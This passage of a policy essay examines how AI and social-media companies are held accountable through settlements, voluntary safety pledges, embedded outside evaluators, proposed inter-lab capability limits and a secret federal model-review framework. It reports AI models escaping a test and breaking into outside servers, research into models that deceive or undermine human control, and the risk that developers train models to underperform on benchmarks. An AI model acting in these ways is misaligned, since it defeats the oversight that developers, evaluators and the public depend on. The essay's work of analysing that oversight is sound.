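States accused Meta of deliberately designing its products to be addictive. A federal judge mostly declined to decide the case without a trial and scheduled one for August 2026, with an advisory jury whose verdict would not bind her, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled with the states that month. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the amount as $18 billion, but California's attorney general announced it as $17 billion.

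This settlement is a proposed consent judgment, so it is more public than the one in *Garcia* and would be easier to enforce. Four months is too short to tell whether children are safer on Instagram. The states also gave up the chance of a finding that Meta's designs broke the law, which other states and families could have cited against other companies.

Meta and Snap, which owns Snapchat, revealed even less when they settled two claims in Los Angeles. Courts there are holding test trials, known as bellwethers, to help lawyers judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. Meta settled during jury selection for the second of these in the autumn of 2026, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports. The following Monday, Snap announced settlements with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social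 Media Harm Trial*. Individual settlements like these are usually confidential and seldom require a company to change its product for anyone else. If companies that face many such claims settle the ones they expect to lose, the test trials also become a less reliable guide to what the remaining claims are worth.

Juries had already awarded $375 million in social media cases by June 2026, according to Stan. Weinstein's experience with asbestos suggests that those verdicts probably made Meta more willing to pay, although Meta was also facing 51 attorneys general and an imminent trial. The verdicts put a dollar value on the claims but did not set a rule.

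The Meta settlement may still have influenced AI companies. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it "whetted the appetite" of state attorneys general, who then made many of the same accusations against OpenAI. A settlement can therefore spread a legal theory that no appeals court has approved, and companies may change their products in response.

### What a family gives up by refusing

A grieving parent has good reasons to settle. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the complaint did not show that Garcia had restricted or monitored her son Sewell's use of technology, or routinely read software warnings. Conway held that the complaint did not have to include such facts. At a trial, however, the companies' lawyers could have questioned Garcia in public about how she had supervised her son.

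Families who sue may also lose control over which other private details become public. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs asked Corley to black out sexual passages in the chat logs. She refused because the shooter had told ChatGPT she was a minor, and its responses to her are a central issue. The decision helps the public understand what happened.

Waiting for an appellate ruling also carries risks. Character.AI later entered bankruptcy, so a family that held out might now be competing with the company's other creditors, though Google could still have paid. An appeal could also have hurt other families in Florida, Georgia and Alabama if the Eleventh Circuit had held that a chatbot's output is protected speech. By settling, Garcia left a favorable order in place for other families to cite.

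For these reasons it would be wrong to blame Garcia for the lack of a precedent. Menkel-Meadow would add that the dispute belonged to Garcia. Some families want publicity. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and has described the boy's conversations with ChatGPT to KQED. But he could reasonably accept a settlement offer next year if the case became too much for him.

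The companies' safety measures are a weaker substitute for a ruling than the compensation is. Character.AI introduced its restrictions on minors in late 2025, before the settlement, and a buyer of the company could drop them. OpenAI can also withdraw its protections for teenagers unless a law or a court order prevents it. A published settlement that a judge can enforce would solve much of this problem for one company's users, even without a ruling on liability.

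Governments can insist on such terms more easily than parents can. British Columbia can pay lawyers for years and has already opposed secrecy in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It could take OpenAI's money and still refuse to settle in private. But it cannot make that choice for the survivors, and OpenAI can make each of them a separate offer.

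## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments, and who checks

Character.AI and OpenAI can withdraw their protections for teenagers, but they won't necessarily do so. Marchant and other supporters of soft law expect companies to keep a promise that their customers, insurers or business partners care about. Critics expect companies to drop it once it becomes expensive. Researchers have tried to find out who is right by comparing what AI companies promised with what they did.

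### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. For example, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, tell governments and each other about risks, label AI-generated images and audio, and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

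*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers searched the 16 companies' own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

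The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple met four (13 percent). On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably reveal more without making their weights easier to steal.

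The study also awards some points generously. Eight companies received full marks for labeling images and audio although they made no models that produce either, and these marks account for about an eighth of all the points in the study. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

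Even a fair score would not show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company described its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies do that anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The results therefore provide little evidence of what companies do when keeping a promise conflicts with their interests.

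The researchers recommend that governments make future commitments precise enough for everyone to know what counts as meeting them. They also want commitments tailored to each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a business that mostly uses other companies' models to guard model weights. Finally, they recommend that companies publish evidence outsiders can verify, such as a report six months after signing on what they changed.

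### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but judging its quality is harder. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities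 would make the company pause. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score does not mean a company broke its promise. But the results suggest that a company could keep its promise with a framework that would rarely constrain what it does.

Nobody has the authority to decide whether a company kept the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety information weeks later. That August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and nobody ruled on which side was right.

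### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, before the Seoul summit, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's model training would not help anyone while its competitors continued. On this view, if one careful company paused, less careful ones could end up with the most capable models. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development in some circumstances, and Anthropic said it would publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

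Critics replied that the pledge had been meant for this situation. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organizers cited the dropped pledge, and the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than a thousand people signed, including some who want faster AI development.

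Kaplan may be right about the effects of a lone pause, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too and could have made its promise conditional on their behavior from the start. People who relied on the original wording, such as employees choosing where to work, had no remedy when it changed. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a similar promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain, although each company decides for itself what counts as an intolerable risk.

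Companies sometimes slow down without having promised to. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' view, that competitive pressure always outweighs safety. However, each company decided how much to slow down and when to end the slowdown, so outsiders could not hold either to it.

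### How a pledge acquires legal force

A company that breaks a public promise may have misled the people who believed it. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

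The FTC developed this approach largely through privacy cases. In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart went bankrupt and tried to sell its customer list, although it had promised never to share the information. The FTC sued, and Toysmart destroyed the list after a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000. The attorneys general who oppose the sale of Character.AI's chat histories could use the same argument if the company made a similar promise.

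A federal case often takes two steps to produce a serious penalty. Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and the resulting 2012 order required it to stop misleading users. When the FTC later accused it of violating the order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, as those suing OpenAI are doing.

AI safety pledges are harder to enforce this way than privacy promises. The states suing OpenAI cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. To win on that point alone, a state might have to show that parents would have cared about the pledge when they decided to let their children use ChatGPT. A claim that the product was safe for teenagers is much more clearly relevant to that decision. A judge may also dismiss a vague promise, such as one to develop AI responsibly,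 as a boast that no reasonable customer relies on.

A company that promises to test every model and secretly stops has probably misled its customers. If it announces beforehand that it will stop testing, it probably has not misled them, at least about models it releases after the announcement. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to be honest about their promises but little reason to keep them. It probably would not have prevented Anthropic from openly dropping its pledge to pause.

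The risk of being sued also makes companies wary of promising anything. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure each commitment matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models. A committee could then compare a company's pledge with its internal documents even if nobody had a legal claim.

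This advice conflicts with Wang and colleagues' recommendation that commitments be precise. A future plaintiff could check whether a company kept a promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety, but could hardly test a promise to take safety seriously. Unless a law requires the promise, as California's SB 53 does for safety frameworks, a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording.

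### Letting evaluators inside

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give the results to an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

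The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it includes a way to check compliance. But the auditors' reports go to the company's directors, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted evidence the public could examine. How much the public learns depends on the contract between each company and its evaluator.

Amodei had already made a stronger promise that month, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to check whether it followed its safety practices. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI.

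The first evaluator at Anthropic was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six of its staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. METR would see the information and publish its conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

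OpenAI's agreements, announced on November 16, give each of four evaluators a narrower task. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type and can set its own priorities within that run.

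Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

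| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
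| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected internal tests and records of past runs | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mostly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before evaluators revealed them. A short delay is common in computer security, where an early announcement can help attackers. But it could also let a company release a model before customers learn what an evaluator found. METR finished its on-site work at Anthropic on October 29 and published its first report under the arrangement a week later.

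The rules on talking to employees matter too, because documents may not reveal what engineers are worried about. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

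Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such work and it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

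Altman's promise was short and public, so outsiders could compare it with the contracts and see the gap within two months, partly because Apollo and Transluce had negotiated the right to publish their terms. The public could check this voluntary commitment much as Wang and colleagues recommended, but could only complain about the result.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of what such a contract can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff started on August 12, two months before the public announcement, and did the work of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

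METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This matters outside the company because some researchers fear that AI systems will start improving themselves faster than anyone can control.

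But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors speed up. This is a serious reason, since a report on the dangers of rapid progress could add to those dangers by revealing such details. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

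The arrangement also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had concluded in August that its most recent models did not pose a high risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without outside access, only Anthropic could have judged whether its models had reached a threshold it had set itself.

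Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the work, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The last point is the most important, because an AI company may choose not to renew an evaluator's contract after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor for one.

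An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its work without anyone asking it to. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of an earlier assessment, for example by leading it to let participants withdraw silently. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that this pressure has limits, although one mild disagreement is weak evidence.

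Cotra has a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Accountants can audit a company privately because they broadly agree on how to do it, and readers know what their approval means. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can dispute the conclusions and develop better methods.

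The redacted report supports her argument. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently. The contract gave Anthropic a forum that could question it and publish an answer, which is some accountability in Bovens's sense. But it provided much less public reasoning, because the public received a judgment without most of the reasons for it.

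### Agreements among the laboratories

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors had made no equivalent promise. A joint agreement could solve that problem, provided the companies could measure what they were limiting and the law allowed them to limit it.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

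Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose a model gave four successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses (2, 2, 8 and 8) gives 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the model's perplexity on that text. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the laboratories could agree not to build a model below a certain perplexity without new safeguards.

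Perplexity is precise and inexpensive to measure, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as dangerous. On December 4, Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a laboratory might make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its ability to write software or break into a computer.

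Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at carrying out plans without improving its predictions of text. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage companies to do more of this training, which OpenAI and Anthropic had recently slowed after their models broke into outside systems.

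Even a good measure would not remove the legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

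The subscribers must first show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging that competitors behaved the same way is not enough, since each may have had its own reasons. Several executives who say in public that AI is moving too fast may simply share an opinion. A signed deal on capability limits would make an agreement much easier to prove.

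Companies accused of violating antitrust law could not rely on safety as a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself. An agreement among AI companies to release weaker models, or to release models later, looks similar because it would also limit competition in the name of safety. Shared testing standards are legally safer, because courts often accept standards that help customers and leave companies free to compete.

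Under the September accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. White House approval would not necessarily protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of oil companies' plan to prop up prices did not give the companies immunity. Congress could grant immunity by statute.

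Anthropic can therefore legally promise to pause on its own, which it considers futile, but the joint promise it would prefer is legally dangerous. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts for their views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what they would allow. With such guidance, the laboratories would know when officials planned to sue, but private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue them.

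## What the public can see of government testing agreements

Apollo Research and Transluce have published the main terms on which they examine OpenAI's models, but the public has mostly not seen the terms on which US officials examine models from OpenAI and its main competitors. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a list of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help criminals. Critics object mainly because the government has also withheld rules that apply to every developer in its review scheme.

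### What officials have announced

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said in a press release that the institute would receive major new models before and after their release, study their risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The press release did not include the memoranda.

The American and British institutes published some test results in joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. The Congressional Research Service found that these memoranda do not provide for public transparency, but such an agreement can still leave room for publication.

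By May 2026 the institute had become CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under "updated MOUs".

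Outsiders can infer what changed only by comparing two press releases. The first concentrated on safety risks and how to reduce them. The second emphasized national security and international competition in AI, and did not mention the British institute. It also gave some new details about the testing. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. CAISI says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. This flexibility may be sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how much the parties may change without telling anyone.

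CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. This is good evidence that voluntary agreements can give a government access, but it is no evidence that the testing made any model safer. The announcement did not identify the models, describe the evaluators' findings, or mention whether a developer changed or delayed a product as a result.

CAISI had also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them. A testing center may find it easier to publish criticism of a foreign developer than of an American one whose cooperation it needs.

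### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. New models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

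The order gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework for cooperation between developers and the government, and a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The benchmarks were meant to measure how good models are at hacking and to set the threshold for what counts as a covered frontier model.

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials also choose "trusted partners", outside organizations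 that may use the model before its general release. Those partners might use it to repair their own software before criminals have a similar tool.

The developer can decline to take part, since the order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review covers a narrower range of dangers than CAISI's agreements do. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

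### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it or name the companies that had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three people familiar with the discussions said that only companies in the process would receive the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

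Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models, meaning those not released for download, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

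The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. The rule would address the danger of a model causing harm inside a company before its release, which many earlier proposals overlooked. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

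Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt from government review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) described the exemption as applying to American open models and thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the companies most likely to face review.

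The government can download an open model and test it after release, as it did with DeepSeek's, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for a dangerous open model than for a dangerous closed one. But the government has no practical way to make a Chinese developer submit a model early, and a review that applied only to American open models could put their developers at a disadvantage.

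According to Nolan, some smaller companies expect to gain from the exemption because they would face fewer obstacles than the market leaders, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the largest companies have read the rules and their smaller competitors have not. A start-up with a closed model near the threshold would have to guess what the government wants, while three of its rivals helped revise the draft.

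### Attempts to obtain it

More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged the White House in September to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Neither group could compel an answer, but a congressional committee could subpoena the document after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

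The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to request federal records and to sue if an agency refuses. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, used it on August 7 to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee the scheme without seeing its terms, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Companies left out of the scheme cannot learn why. If the group is right, the officials who run the scheme are not accountable, in Bovens's sense, to Congress or the courts.

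Protect Democracy also argued that it could not wait for an ordinary lawsuit to finish. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials may apply the rules several times before a judge decides whether the public can read them. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group pointed out that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. State Senator Josh Becker, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported the request in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026).

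The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the White House had published the framework.

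When the government refused to release the records, it supplied an index that briefly described each one and the reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked for such an index, which courts have expected from agencies since a 1973 case. The index lists the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, and a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering the scheme's legal authority.

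In the other 28 records, almost all of them emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished writing the rules.

The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the framework, and some look stronger than others. The first is the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified records. When asked about the framework in August, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain some classified passages. If only some passages are classified, officials would normally have to release the rest, but they say that no part can be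 separated.

They also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. It is not obvious why the law would cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

A third exemption protects internal discussions and legal advice, so that officials can speak frankly before deciding. It offers less protection to the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies must disclose the final policies they apply. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), it held that the exemption did not cover documents an agency had exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests. Officials discussed the framework with companies that had a great deal at stake, so both cases may help Protect Democracy. The government also claims a privilege for communications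 with the president, which may be harder to overcome.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds. If the case reaches a ruling, a judge will have to explain in public which reasons for secrecy are good enough.

A president does not need a statute to invite companies to cooperate, so the missing legal basis does not by itself justify the complaint's alarm. Legal authority matters much more if the government punishes a company for declining.

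### Which parts need to be secret

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tests themselves. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities American officials worry about and perhaps which attacks they know how to carry out. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the published tasks, or to score just under the threshold, without making it any less dangerous.

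The second reason, preventing manipulation of the result, is weaker than it seems. According to Axios, officials can share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers are the ones with a reason to manipulate the result, so hiding the threshold from the public will not prevent manipulation if developers know it. Keeping the individual test questions from everyone would work better.

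Companies have their own reasons for wanting confidentiality, since a review could expose a model's design or release date. The government withheld the names of trusted partners because they came from companies' confidential customer lists. This is a common reason to keep business records private, and publishing the names might also make the partners targets for hackers. But neither reason explains why the criteria for choosing partners are secret. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a partner got early access because it runs an important network or because it has friends in the administration.

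Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the companies' names and the process for granting access. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold. The table separates the parts of the scheme by how well the arguments for secrecy apply to them.

| Part of the scheme | Best reason for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
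| Hacking benchmarks and the exact threshold | Spies and developers could exploit them | The kinds of ability they measure and who sets them |
| Flaws found in an unreleased model | Criminals could use them | A summary once the developer has fixed them |
| Names of trusted partners | Customer lists are commercial secrets, and partners could become targets | The number of partners and the criteria for choosing them |
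| Security around stored models | Thieves could look for gaps | The general requirements, such as access logs |
| Legal authority | Lawyers' advice to officials is confidential | The law or power on which the government relies |
| Timetable, responsible officials and any right of appeal | No strong one | All of it |

The Federal Reserve has long made a similar division in its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks would survive a recession. It publishes the hypothetical recession and each bank's results, but for years it kept important details of its models secret so that banks could not design their business around them. Banks sued over this in 2024, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and take comments on them. This shows that an agency can test powerful companies without hiding the rules. It is less helpful for deciding whether to publish the AI tests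 themselves, because, unlike bank stress tests, they could teach someone how to attack a power grid.

At least some test material on dangerous subjects can be public. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for dangerous uses of chemistry, through a partnership with the government's testing center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

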